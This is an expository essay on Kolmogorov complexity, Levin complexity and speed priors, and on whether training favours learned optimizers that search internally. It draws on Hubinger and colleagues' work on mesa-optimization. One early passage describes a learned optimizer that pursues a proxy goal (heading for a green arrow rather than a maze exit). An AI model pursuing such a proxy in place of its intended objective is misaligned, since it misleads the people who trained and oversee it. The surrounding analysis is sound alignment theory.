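# Kolmogorov Complexity, Levin Complexity and the Cost of Search in a Learned Policy

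## Why a search procedure can be shorter than the answers it finds

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The measure comes from algorithmic information theory and ignores how long the program runs. Levin complexity, a later measure, also penalizes running time. Researchers in AI safety have used both to reason about what kind of program a training process will find. A program that makes good decisions might store its answers, or it might work them out each time by searching. A search program tends to be shorter but slower than one that stores its answers, so which one training finds may depend on whether it in effect penalizes length or time.

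### Policies, stored answers and search

A policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action. A chess program's policy, for example, takes a position and returns a move. The same policy can be implemented in very different ways. A lookup policy stores the answer for each input it must handle. A bundle of heuristics stores rules of thumb ("castle early", "keep the queen at home in the opening") and combines whichever ones apply, so it can handle positions that nobody listed, though it handles some of them badly. Search evaluates several candidates and returns the one that scores best. A chess program searches if it plays out possible continuations and picks the move that leads to the best position it found. Brute-force search, the crudest version, tries candidates one after another and uses no structure in the problem to skip any.

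An observer who sees only the moves may be unable to tell what process produced them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) therefore defines an optimizer by its internal workings. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. The paper's counterexample is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but runs no optimization algorithm; its designer did the optimizing.

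Most current AI systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient descent sets the weights by measuring the network's error on training examples, calculating which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, moving every weight a little that way, and repeating. This is a search through possible settings of the weights, so gradient descent is an optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base optimizer. If the resulting network also runs a search of its own, it is a learned optimizer, which they call a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below". They compare the two optimizers to evolution and the human brain. Evolution produced plants, which carry out fixed heuristics, and also human brains, which plan.

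A learned optimizer may search for the wrong thing. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger gave the example of training mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. A network that looks for the exit and a network that looks for the arrow earn identical scores in these mazes, and they behave differently only when someone moves the arrow. In 2019 this was speculation about future systems. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineer a small network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and present it as a real learned optimizer. They consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal.

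### What Kolmogorov complexity measures

Fix a programming language, and write U(p) for the output of program p in that language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is then

K(x) = min { length of p in bits : U(p) = x }.

The 18-character program `print("01"*500000)`, about 144 bits long, produces a string of a million characters that repeats "01". A record of a million coin tosses is as long, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. The choice of language matters little for large objects, because switching languages changes the Kolmogorov complexity K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two. No algorithm can compute K in general, but any program that produces a string gives an upper limit on the string's K.

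A table of the best move in every legal chess position would have more than 10^40 entries. Yet a program of a few pages could print it, because the program has to contain only the rules of chess and an instruction to follow every line of play to its end. The K of the table is therefore at most a few pages. The program would not finish in the lifetime of the universe, but this does not affect K, because the definition of K does not include runtime.

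The giant table and the few pages of code differ in length, but they implement the same policy, so K is the same for both. If training favours policies with low K, it favours policies that *some* short program could implement, but it might still arrive at a bulky implementation. To draw a conclusion about search, we also have to assume that training favours short programs themselves. Joe Carlsmith, who has written at length on deceptive AI, reports that Hubinger's notion of simplicity is the length of the code for the algorithm itself. He also complains that discussions of the topic are often vague about what "simplicity" means and in what sense training selects for it.

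### The compression argument

Hubinger and colleagues argue that, other things being equal, training somewhat favours learned optimizers. Some tasks demand a very complex policy, but base optimizers generally favour learned algorithms of low complexity. A simple algorithm can produce complex behaviour if it contains a method for finding the details of that behaviour instead of the details themselves. A learned optimizer works this way, so it is a compressed version of whatever policy it ends up carrying out.

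Suppose a learned algorithm receives a maze as input and must output a path from start to finish. In an example with invented figures, the correct path passes 10,000 forks, each with two exits and no pattern to the right choices, so storing the path takes about 10,000 bits. A general maze solver (spread outward from the start, note where each step came from, stop at the exit, trace the way back) fits in a few hundred characters of code, say 3,000 bits. The maze adds nothing to the solver's length because it arrives as input. With only 1,000 forks, the stored path would be the shorter program, but above 3,000 forks the solver is shorter, because its length doesn't grow with the maze.

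Training in this example uses only one maze, but a base optimizer that looked only for the shortest successful program would still find a program that solves all mazes. The training data does not need to be varied if the pressure towards short descriptions is strong enough.

Chess, Go and shogi are larger examples. Each has an enormous number of positions, but one strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, plays well in all of them. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) compares a memorized book of chess openings with a much shorter program that looks ahead and might converge on the same moves. Search doesn't shorten the program for every task. Simple rules already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so there is little left to compress, and random labels have no structure for a classifier to exploit.

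The weakest step is the claim that training favors simple policies. Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons to expect this. Engineers often add explicit penalties on the weights or make parts of the network share them. Neural networks seem to learn simple functions even without such penalties, and a network of limited size has to use its capacity efficiently. The alignment researcher johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, adds an argument from volume. If a policy needs fewer weights, more weights can take any value without disturbing it, so it occupies a larger share of the possible settings and training is more likely to find it. None of this establishes that the simplicity training favors is program length. Evolution, as Hubinger and colleagues note, acts through DNA, which forces compression, whereas gradient descent sets the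 weights directly and has no such bottleneck. Gradient descent also moves by small improvements. A search procedure may need many of its parts in place before it improves anything, in which case training could miss it however short it is. Hubinger said on AXRP that he did not know whether optimizers are simple in the terms that matter for real networks.

Comparing search with a lookup table also makes search look better than it should, because no one expects a network to store 10^40 chess moves. The realistic alternative is a set of heuristics, which can be far shorter than the table and far faster than the search. Hubinger and colleagues thought tuned heuristics were the more likely result for many models of their day, which used far more computation in training than in deployment.

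### How varied environments shift the work

Their second argument concerns where the effort of finding good actions goes, and they put it as a toy model. They measure optimization power in bits, one bit for each halving of the space of possibilities, so picking the best of 2^x candidates takes x bits. An environment consists of N different instances, and each needs a completely distinct policy. The base optimizer has P bits to spend in total, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. The learned algorithm can apply x bits of its own to whichever instance it faces, and f(x) is what the base optimizer must spend to build an algorithm capable of that. The remainder, P − f(x), goes into tuning the policy directly and has to cover all N instances. If training picks the x that gives each instance the most optimization, the result is

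x* = arg max over x of [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ], with P − f(x) ≥ 0,

where "arg max" means the value of x that makes the bracket largest.

Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified. As an example, let P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², so that each further bit of search ability takes more to build than the last.

| Instances N | Search by the model, x* | Tuning per instance, (P − x²)/N | Total per instance |
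| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 9,999.75 | 10,000.25 |
| 20 | 10 | 495 | 505 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

With one instance, training supplies practically all of the optimization. With 100 instances, the model supplies 40% of the optimization each instance receives, and with 200 it supplies all of it. One more bit of search ability x takes f′(x) bits of training effort once but adds a bit of optimization in each of the N instances, so x rises until f′(x) = N, as long as the budget lasts.

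The model favors search in two ways. First, it splits the tuning budget N ways, which understates what heuristics can do, because real instances share structure and a heuristic tuned on one often works on others. Second, it assumes that f does not depend on N. Hubinger and colleagues defend this by arguing that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same everywhere, though they admit that the independence cannot be complete. The assumption seems generous to search, since efficient searches usually rely on knowledge of their domain, and a more varied world may require more of it. Hubinger and colleagues also concede that N is vague, because an environment can be divided into instances at several levels.

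The formula leaves out running time, which is an important gap when measuring how much computation a search takes. According to a footnote, x must have some maximum because the learned algorithm has limited computing power, but below that maximum the formula adds no penalty for search at runtime. Yet 50 bits of brute-force search means going through about 10^15 candidates for a single decision.

The maze argument and the toy model also give different results for a single instance. In the table above, N = 1 leaves the model almost nothing to search for, whereas in the maze one instance is enough to favor search. This is because the toy model measures effort spent in training, while the maze argument measures the length of the finished program. A training process could be sensitive to either without being sensitive to the other.

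### Two penalties that pull apart

Search has less of an advantage when a complexity measure counts running time as well as program length. On AXRP, Hubinger compared an optimizer with a lookup table that behaves identically. The table is huge because it spells out every answer, but fetching an entry takes almost no time. The optimizer is much smaller but slower, since it must generate and compare options before it can act. Programmers similarly use more memory to save time when they store a function's past results instead of recomputing them.

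Hubinger and colleagues therefore hypothesize that penalizing description length favours learned optimizers and that penalizing running time disfavours them. A time penalty favours networks that contain finished heuristics, because the base optimizer has already done the work during training. They also conjecture, and label this speculative, that the smallest or shallowest logic circuit for a problem can never be a learned optimizer. The hypothesis about penalties is plausible, but they gave no experiment or proof for it. It also doesn't cover a process that penalizes both length and time, as Levin complexity and the related speed priors do. In that case, the result must depend on how heavily a bit of program is weighted relative to a step of runtime.

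### Narrow and broad senses of "search"

How much a time penalty hurts search depends on what "search" means. In the narrow sense, which Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues use in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, search is an algorithm that considers many plans and picks the best by some criterion. In the broad sense, it is any general problem solving. johnswentworth uses "general-purpose search" for a process that takes a problem or goal from a wide class and returns a plan that solves it. He reports that people in one discussion had radically different ideas of what "search" meant.

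His example is a trip to the grocery store. A person with a full calendar first finds a free slot, because time is the tightest constraint, and then chooses whichever shop is near where they will be. This rules out most plans without listing or scoring them. Solving linear equations by elimination goes further, since it computes the answer directly and evaluates no candidates. Neither method is much of a search in the narrow sense, and both can be fast. *Searching for Search* lists natural selection and gradient descent among the processes that not everyone agrees to count as search.

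So an argument that search is too slow for training to favour may be right about enumerating candidates and wrong about general problem solving. Below, "search" without qualification means enumerating and evaluating candidates. The compute this takes is easier to calculate, as the number of candidates times the work of evaluating each, and it is closer to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer.

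It remains unclear whether gradient descent penalizes program length, running time, some mixture of the two, or a quantity that correlates with neither. Given that penalty, when should we expect training to produce a learned optimizer?

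## How Levin complexity and speed priors charge for runtime

To penalize both length and running time, a measure needs an exchange rate between bits and steps. Levin complexity sets the rate with a logarithm. Write |p| for the length of program p in bits and t(p, x) for the number of steps p takes to output x. Then

Kt(x) = min over p of { |p| + log2 t(p, x) }.

Doubling the runtime adds 1 to the logarithm, so it raises Levin complexity as much as one extra bit of program does. A program that is 20 bits (two and a half characters of code) shorter than another can be a million times slower and have about the same Levin complexity.

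*Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) gives two simple bounds on Kt. The Kt of a string w is at least log2 |w|, because writing w takes at least |w| steps. It is at most |w| + log2 |w| plus a constant, because a program can contain w and copy it out. For example, a 144-bit program prints the million-character string that repeats "01". At one step per character, the runtime adds 20 bits, for a total of about 164. A record of a million coin tosses has a Kt of roughly 1,000,020.

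Unlike K, Kt is computable. No algorithm can compute K in general, because a program that is still running might eventually output x. For Kt, a search can stop running a program once the logarithm of its runtime exceeds an upper bound on Kt(x), because that program cannot achieve the minimum. Checking every program this way takes exponential time. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm can compute Kt is a long-standing open problem, according to the survey *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026).

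### Where the exchange rate comes from

The logarithm comes from Levin's universal search, a method for finding a program that solves a problem when the program's length and running time are unknown. Trying programs one at a time could fail because the first might never stop, so Levin's method gives every program some time and shorter programs more. In phase i, every program p of at most i bits runs for 2^(i−|p|) steps. The next phase restarts these programs with twice as many steps each and adds programs one bit longer.

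Suppose program A has 3 bits and needs 16 steps, while program B has 5 bits and needs 2 steps.

| Phase | Steps for A (needs 16) | Steps for B (needs 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | – |
| 4 | 2 | – |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 8 | 2, finishes |
| 7 | 16, finishes | 4 |

B is longer, but the search finds it first. In general, p finishes in phase i if 2^(i−|p|) ≥ t(p, x), or, taking logarithms, if i ≥ |p| + log2 t(p, x). The first phase in which any program outputs x is therefore Kt(x), rounded up. Adding one bit to the program or doubling its runtime delays the discovery by one phase, which is why the two count equally in Kt.

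Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so repeating the earlier work adds relatively little time. Marcus Hutter's guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* accordingly describes Kt(x) as the logarithm of the time universal search needs to produce x, excluding the time for checking answers. Levin (1984), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, states that trying candidate solutions in order of increasing Kt solves any search problem as fast as any algorithm can, up to a constant factor, but the constant is enormous. A 100-bit program receives about one part in 2^100 of the search's time, so finding it takes some 10^30 times as long as running it. For this reason, Hutter's guide describes the method as inapplicable in this form.

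The derivation justifies a penalty of one bit per doubling of runtime for a process that starts from nothing and divides its time among all programs. Gradient descent instead adjusts a single network step by step, and nothing in Levin's argument implies that it trades program length against runtime at the same rate, or at any fixed rate.

### From a cost to a probability

A prior is a probability distribution that a predictor starts with before it sees any data. For the Solomonoff prior, imagine feeding coin tosses as input to a universal computer, one that can run any program, and asking how likely its output is to begin with x. The tosses spell out a given program p with probability 2^(−|p|), so

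M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

To predict the next bit after x, the predictor compares M(x0) with M(x1). Short programs dominate the sum that defines M, however slow they are, and no algorithm can compute M.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a computable alternative, the speed prior, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). He starts from a postulate about resources: the total probability of everything that takes longer than t steps to compute should be inversely proportional to t. His algorithm FAST runs Levin's phases but merely lists the outputs instead of testing them as solutions. Since each phase takes roughly twice as long as the last, he gives it half the weight:

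S_Fast(x) = Σ over phases i of 2^(−i) × Σ 2^(−|p|), where the inner sum covers the programs that output x in phase i.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define a variant that uses the Kt cost directly:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x).

Levin search tries programs in decreasing order of this same quantity, as *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) points out.

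The two definitions look unrelated until S_Fast is put in the same form. Program p first outputs x in the phase numbered about |p| + log2 t. There it contributes 2^(−i) × 2^(−|p|), which comes to about 2^(−2|p|)/t. It contributes again in every later phase, but by half as much each time, so all the repeats together only double the amount. Up to a constant factor, then,

S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x).

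S_Fast penalizes a program's length twice. Schmidhuber's procedure for sampling from it, GUESS, tosses a coin until heads comes up and, if this took i tosses, allows 2^i steps. It then runs the computer and, whenever the program asks for another input bit, tosses the coin to choose the bit and halves the allowance. A long program is therefore unlikely both because all of its bits have to come up right and because the starting allowance has to leave enough steps after all the halvings.

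Despite its name, S_Fast gives runtime less weight relative to program length than S_Kt does. A program that is one bit shorter than another can be twice as slow and still have the same weight under S_Kt, or four times as slow under S_Fast. If it is 10 bits shorter, it can be about a thousand times as slow under S_Kt and about a million times as slow under S_Fast.

### What the speed priors guarantee

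Schmidhuber showed that S_Fast has two properties that justify the name "speed prior", and Filan and colleagues proved them for S_Kt too. One is a version of the postulate: under S_Kt, the strings that no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t. This holds because every program for such a string takes more than t steps, so dividing its weight by its runtime shrinks the weight by more than a factor of t, and the undivided weights add up to at most 1.

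The other property concerns long sequences. Suppose a program p prints the first n symbols of a sequence within f(n) steps, and let g(n) be a function that grows faster than f(n). As n increases, programs that need more than g(n) steps contribute a vanishing share of the prior's weight on the sequence. In the proof for S_Kt, the ratio of the slow programs' weight to the fast ones' is at most 2^|p| × f(n)/g(n), where |p| is the length of p in bits. But if p has 1,000 bits, this bound excludes nothing until the slow programs are more than 2^1000 times slower, so a speed prior can go on favouring short, slow programs at every length anyone will observe.

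Filan and colleagues also asked how well the priors predict. A predictor guesses each symbol in turn and suffers a loss between 0 and 1. Let L be the expected total loss after n symbols for a predictor that uses S_Kt, and L* the loss for one that knows the true distribution. They proved that

L − L* ≤ 2D + 2√(L* × D), with D = O(log n),

meaning that D grows at most in proportion to log n. The result requires that a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the true distribution, that is, calculate the probability of any string to within a constant factor. The constants hidden in O(log n) depend on the distribution.

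If the sequence is deterministic and correct guesses incur no loss, L* is zero and the predictor makes O(log n) mistakes, where the logarithm comes from the penalty on runtime. Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints the first n symbols in n² steps. After a million symbols, its Kt value is about 1,040 bits and the bound is roughly 1,440 mistakes, of which the time term accounts for 55. The Solomonoff prior does better in theory. For a computable sequence with a self-delimiting description of k bits, its total error never exceeds k ln 2 plus a constant, however long the sequence, as Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) recall in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*. This bound requires no assumption about how fast the sequence can be computed.

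S_Fast likewise makes O(log n) mistakes on deterministic sequences that a program can print in polynomial time. The proof fails for random sequences because a program that reproduces a run of coin tosses must contain the outcomes, and S_Fast counts those bits twice. The resulting bound on the loss can grow in proportion to n, which is useless because no predictor can lose more than n. Filan and colleagues suspected that no guarantee like the one for S_Kt holds here, but left the question open. Schmidhuber's earlier guarantee, described in *The New AI*, covers only data drawn from a prior that S_Fast dominates, meaning one that never exceeds a fixed multiple of S_Fast.

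The question still seems to be open. Recent progress has concerned a different prior, which runs random programs for a fixed number of steps. Goldberg and colleagues' survey describes a proof that if a fast algorithm could estimate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, another fast algorithm could predict the output of any short, fast randomized program. But the existence of such an estimator would also rule out one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Much of cryptography relies on these functions, so most cryptographers would expect that no such estimator exists.

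Both speed priors are slow to compute. The table gives the time Filan and colleagues' algorithms need to approximate each one to any chosen accuracy, as a function of string length.

| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any string | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Start of a sequence that a program can print in polynomial time | polynomial | exponential |

The difference comes from the long programs. After k phases of FAST, the remaining programs can add at most 2^(−k) to S_Fast. For S_Kt the corresponding limit is about 2/k, because there are so many long programs that their small weights add up. In general, neither prior can be approximated in polynomial time. If a fast algorithm could approximate one of them, another fast program could use it to print the less likely symbol at every step. A predictor based on the approximation would then be wrong every time on a polynomial-time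 sequence, where it should make only O(log n) mistakes.

### Time limits and circuits

Time-bounded complexity replaces the price with a deadline:

K^T(x) = min { |p| : p outputs x within T steps }.

As T grows, K^T(x) falls towards K(x). Kt(x) is the minimum over all T of K^T(x) + log2 T.

A circuit is a network of logic gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, in which signals only move forward from the inputs to the output. It has no program and no loops, so repeating an operation takes a new set of gates each time. A circuit's size is its number of gates, which measures both how many operations it performs, since each gate operates once per run, and how long its description is, since s gates take on the order of s × log s bits to write down. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which measures how long the answer takes if every gate operates as soon as its inputs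 arrive.

Goldberg and colleagues describe a small circuit as a compressed table that can be read one entry at a time. A yes-or-no function of n input bits has 2^n answers, one for each input, and the circuit can compute any one of them without computing the others. They also note that circuits of threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough, are a discrete analogue of neural networks.

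These measures account for runtime in three ways. Kt and the speed priors apply a penalty that grows with the logarithm of runtime. Circuit size applies a penalty proportional to the number of operations. K^T sets a fixed limit on runtime, as does a network with a fixed number of layers. The example below uses invented rates to compare them.

| Runtime in steps | Logarithmic: 1 bit per doubling | Proportional: 1 bit per 1,000 steps | Ceiling of 10^7 steps |
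| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^3 | 10 bits | 1 bit | no charge |
| 10^6 | 20 bits | 1,000 bits | no charge |
| 10^9 | 30 bits | 1,000,000 bits | too slow |

For a program of several thousand bits, the logarithmic penalty hardly matters in any row. The proportional penalty is negligible in the top row and outweighs everything else in the bottom row. A ceiling has no effect on programs that finish within it and rules out the rest, however short they are. Saying that a training process "penalizes runtime" is therefore incomplete without the form of the penalty and its size, which is the rate for a logarithmic or proportional penalty and T for a ceiling.

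### Applying the measures to policies

Kt and K^T are defined for a single string, whereas a policy runs again for each new input. One option is to write the policy's answers as one long string and measure the complexity of that string. But a program that prints all the answers together can share work between them, which a policy that receives one input at a time may be unable to do. The other option is to measure the program that answers each input on request, which requires choosing which runtime to count.

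Suppose a policy takes 1,000 steps on 999 of every 1,000 inputs and a billion steps on the other one. Its worst-case runtime is a billion steps, which gives a logarithmic penalty of 30 bits. Its average runtime is about a million steps, which gives 20 bits. Averaging the logarithms instead of the runtimes gives 10 bits. A ceiling of 10^7 steps per input would exclude the policy, although it is nearly always fast. For a circuit, all three penalties are equal because every input passes through the same gates.

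Whether to use total or average runtime depends on how the penalty grows with runtime. If the penalty is logarithmic, using the total over N inputs instead of the average adds log2 N to every policy's score and leaves their ranking unchanged. If it is proportional, using the total multiplies the runtime penalty by N, and with enough inputs the length of the program stops mattering. An average also requires choosing which inputs to include and how often each is assumed to occur. Training and deployment inputs may give different averages.

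Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, applies a measure like Kt to agents that perform tasks. The measure adds a policy's length to the logarithm of its expected number of steps per trial. He objects to using the maximum, because a single peak can make it very large, and finds that the mean and the sum are no better when an agent computes something at every tick of a clock. An agent that waits for 10,000 ticks would be penalized for doing almost nothing. He therefore adds an instruction that puts the agent to sleep until a set time, and he does not count the steps in between.

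He also has to set a minimum score for the policy, because the runtime of a task's policy is undefined without one. One of his tasks, which researchers have given to dolphins and sea lions, is to pick the panel with fewer dots. A program can do this without counting, by sampling random points on each panel and choosing the panel where fewer of them land on a dot. It scores 0.87 with 100 points per panel, 0.85 with 50 and 0.75 with 10. If the minimum score is 0.8, 50 points are enough, and the policy takes half as long as with 100.

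The last choice is the reference machine, the computer or programming language used to count bits and steps. Changing it alters K by at most a constant, but Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, warns that the constant can matter. For any given string, a suitable choice of machine can make the difference as large as one likes. For instance, a language with a built-in maze solver would reduce the 3,000-bit solver from the earlier example to a few bits.

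Runtime also depends on the machine. A universal machine may take longer than the machine it simulates by a factor of about log t, according to *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022). For a billion steps, that factor is about 30, which adds 5 bits to Kt. Filan and colleagues allow any polynomial slowdown. If t steps become t², the logarithmic penalty for a billion steps rises from 30 bits to 60, while a proportional penalty grows a billionfold and a fixed time limit may exclude a program that previously ran well within it. The right measure of time also depends on how much the hardware can do in parallel. Circuit depth is the better measure if many gates can operate at once, and circuit size is better if only one can.

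## What search costs under each measure

Suppose a task has one correct answer, a 1,000-bit string. A lookup policy contains the string and prints it in about 2^10 steps. A brute-force search program is only 200 bits long, including a test that recognizes the right answer. It goes through the 2^1000 possible strings and takes 2^20 steps, about a million, to test each one. These figures are invented, and the comparison ignores small constants and does not come from the literature.

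| Measure | Brute-force search | Stored answer | Cheaper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K: length | 200 bits | 1,000 bits | search |
| Kt: length + log2 of runtime | 200 + 1,020 = 1,220 bits | 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 bits | storage |
| S_Fast: 2 × length + log2 of runtime | 400 + 1,020 = 1,420 bits | 2,000 + 10 = 2,010 bits | search |
| Circuit size | 2^1020 operations | 1,000 operations | storage |

Under a speed prior, a program's weight halves with each extra bit of penalty. The 210-bit gap in the Kt row means S_Kt gives the stored answer 2^210 times the weight of the search. Under S_Fast, with the penalty implied by the formula Filan and colleagues derived, the search gets 2^590 times the weight of the stored answer.

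The search would take about 10^307 steps, more than any physical computer could perform, yet it ranks ahead of the other program under both K and S_Fast. A time limit can exclude the search. If these two programs were the only ones available, K^T would be 1,000 bits for every limit from 2^10 steps up to 2^1020, where it would drop to 200.

Storing the answer also takes less circuit depth than searching for it, but the gap is much smaller than for circuit size. A circuit with a fixed output needs almost no depth. A search circuit can test all 2^1000 strings at once and then select the one that passes in about 1,000 further layers, so its depth is little more than that of one test. That is perhaps a million layers if the test's steps have to run in sequence.

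### Why the length of the answer cancels

The Kt result holds for other numbers too. Let the search program have s bits, let each test take c steps, and let printing the stored answer take r steps. For an n-bit answer, Kt is then s + n + log2 c with search and n + log2 r with storage. Both include n because the stored answer takes up n bits of the program, while brute force multiplies the runtime by 2^n, which the logarithm turns into n bits. Kt is therefore higher with search by s + log2(c/r) bits, which is 200 + 10 in this example, and a longer answer does not reduce the difference.

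Luck makes little difference. On average the search finds the answer halfway through the list, which saves one bit. If 2^100 of the strings would pass the test, the search needs only about 2^900 attempts, but storing an answer also takes fewer bits. There are about 2^900 programs of 900 bits, and each has roughly one chance in 2^900 of printing an acceptable string, so one of the acceptable strings probably has a description of about 900 bits.

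Under S_Fast, n no longer cancels, because each stored bit adds 2 to the score, while each doubling of the search adds 1. The score is 2s + n + log2 c for search and 2n + log2 r for storage. Search therefore scores lower when the answer is longer than 2s + log2(c/r) bits, which is 410 bits in this example.

### Weak time penalties lead to an inner search

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached the same cancellation by a different argument. He imagined searching for a program M with some property P, such as splitting a huge network into two parts with few links between them. M is reasonably short and fast, but P is much easier to write down than M, and a quick test can check whether a program has P.

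If T is large enough, the shortest program that has property P and finishes within T steps will be a search rather than M. It will amount to "find the shortest program with property P that finishes within T′ steps, then run it", where T′ is smaller than T. This program is shorter than M because it contains a description of P but none of M. The inner search could itself find another search with an even smaller limit. One reply to Christiano pointed out that T′ has to be much smaller than T, since the inner search must run every candidate it considers, perhaps several times. Following the chain of searches should therefore lead to M fairly quickly.

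A penalty of one bit per doubling of runtime is just large enough to prevent this when the inner search is brute force. Searching over one more bit doubles the runtime, so the added time penalty cancels the saving in length. Christiano concluded that, where P is simple, the speed prior has the weakest time penalty that makes sense, and he called that penalty very mild.

His example of a weaker penalty charges one bit for each quadrupling of runtime. Suppose M has 1,000 bits and takes 2^2000 steps.

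- Running M directly costs 1,000 + 2,000/2 = 2,000 bits.
- An inner search that tries programs in order of Kt reaches M after about 2^3000 steps. If its own code is short enough to neglect, it costs 3,000/2 = 1,500 bits.

The 3,000 is the Kt value of M, which is its length in bits (1,000) plus the base-2 logarithm of its runtime (2,000). As in Levin's universal search, this value is also the base-2 logarithm of the time the inner search takes.

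So Christiano's weak penalty of one bit per quadrupling of runtime selects an inner search, which then selects its program under the stronger penalty of one bit per doubling. S_Fast also has the weak penalty, which is why brute force could be favored in the S_Fast row above.

The standard speed prior has the same weakness when the inner search is better than brute force. Christiano supposed that some local search, which improves a candidate a little at a time, can find a 1,000-bit program in 2^500 steps. The speed prior penalizes that search by about 500 bits, but penalizes a stored copy of the program by at least 1,000. Each doubling of the search's runtime replaces two bits of stored program, so the effective penalty on runtime becomes two bits per doubling. An even better search would raise it further. Christiano guessed that the best available search algorithm sets the real limit, and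 that it may not be meaningful to speak of the "simplest" program under any weaker time penalty.

The argument depends on P being short. In ordinary machine learning the property is usually "fits these training examples", and an inner search would have to contain the examples to check it. Christiano made this point himself, noting that in traditional settings the model is simpler than the data it has to fit. He thought this was still broadly, though not literally, true of modern networks. His analysis applies better to goals that are short to state but hard to achieve, such as winning a game or satisfying a consistency condition.

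### How much cleverness pays for itself

In the 1,000-bit example, a search that tests 2^b candidates has a Kt complexity of 200 + b + 20, which is below the stored answer's 1,010 when b is less than 790. The search would therefore have to test fewer than one in 2^210 of the candidates. Any code that narrows the search adds to the 200 bits, so each added bit must at least halve the number of candidates left to test to avoid raising the total. Under circuit size, no amount of narrowing would be enough, because a single test takes a million operations and the stored answer takes 1,000.

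Faster testing helps a little. Suppose a quick check of 2^10 steps rejects all but one candidate in 2^10, and only the survivors get the full test of 2^20 steps. The average time per candidate falls to about 2^11 steps, which saves 9 bits. Christiano suggested this kind of screening to improve on brute force, provided that a rough estimate of P is much faster than a reliable one.

In *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?*, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski offers a tentative argument that a program that finds a solution by intelligent search never has more weight under the speed prior than the solution itself. The argument assumes that an agent can be intelligent only by searching with brute force or by using built-in knowledge to speed up its search, in which case the bits of knowledge cancel the bits of time saved. Demski called the argument "very fake" and the assumption possibly crazy.

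A commenter's counterexample is a system of linear equations in which every unknown is 0 or 1 and sums wrap around, so that 1 + 1 = 0. With 1,000 unknowns there are 2^1000 candidate solutions, and checking one takes about a million steps, or 2^20, so trying them all takes about 2^1020 steps. Gaussian elimination, which removes unknowns one by one, needs about 1,000^3 steps, or 2^30. Using it lowers the time term in Kt from 1,020 bits to 30, and the code for elimination does not grow with the number of unknowns. A few hundred bits of knowledge can therefore save any number of bits of search if the system is large enough.

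Elimination is a search only in the broad sense. The same commenter thought Demski's assumption more plausible for NP-hard problems, which have no known algorithm that is fast on every instance. But the commenter doubted the assumption because, if it held for intelligence in general, any intelligent agent would need an enormous description, and nobody could construct one by a better method than brute force.

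Another commenter tried to check it against human beings. Demski had suggested that people are clever because evolution put a large amount of compressed advice into their genes. The commenter put the human genome at about 4 billion bits and humanity's total runtime, counting every firing of every neuron, at about 10^36 steps. The logarithm of the runtime adds only 120 bits. If the assumption were right, humanity could not have produced anything that required much more than 4 billion bits of selection, and a large enough pile of books seems to exceed that. Someone replied that a short program can produce output that looks highly selected. A 20-gigabyte file containing only the letter "a" would almost never arise at random, but it takes only a few bits to describe. The reply seems right, because a file's size is a poor measure of how much advice was needed to produce it. The genome estimate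 also leaves out the information people take in from their surroundings.

Training is another source of such advice. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, study tasks in which a checker can verify any proposed solution, so a solver with unlimited time needs to learn nothing. They prove that past data can speed up the best possible solver by a factor of 2^I, where I is the number of bits of information that the data and the solution share. For example, cutting the candidates from 2^20 to 2^10 corresponds to 10 bits of shared information. They define this information through K, which ignores how long a solver needs to extract it from the data, so a real system may gain less. Their result also gives a reason to expect that a time penalty changes what a model learns, because without one, a solver that uses brute force does as well as one that has learned from the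 data.

### Many inputs with different answers

A policy usually has to answer more than one question, so suppose it must handle M inputs, each with its own 20-bit answer, and that no fast rule predicts one answer from another. The search program is still 200 bits long, and testing a candidate takes 2^10 steps, so trying all 2^20 candidates takes 2^30 steps per query. The inputs arrive one at a time, and the table counts the time spent on one query. It omits the few bits that looking up a stored answer would add to Kt and S_Fast.

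| Measure | Search | Storage | Search is cheaper from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K | 200 bits | 20M bits | M = 11 |
| Kt | 230 bits | 20M bits | M = 12 |
| S_Fast | 430 bits | 40M bits | M = 11 |
| Circuit size | 2^30 operations | 20M operations | M ≈ 54 million |

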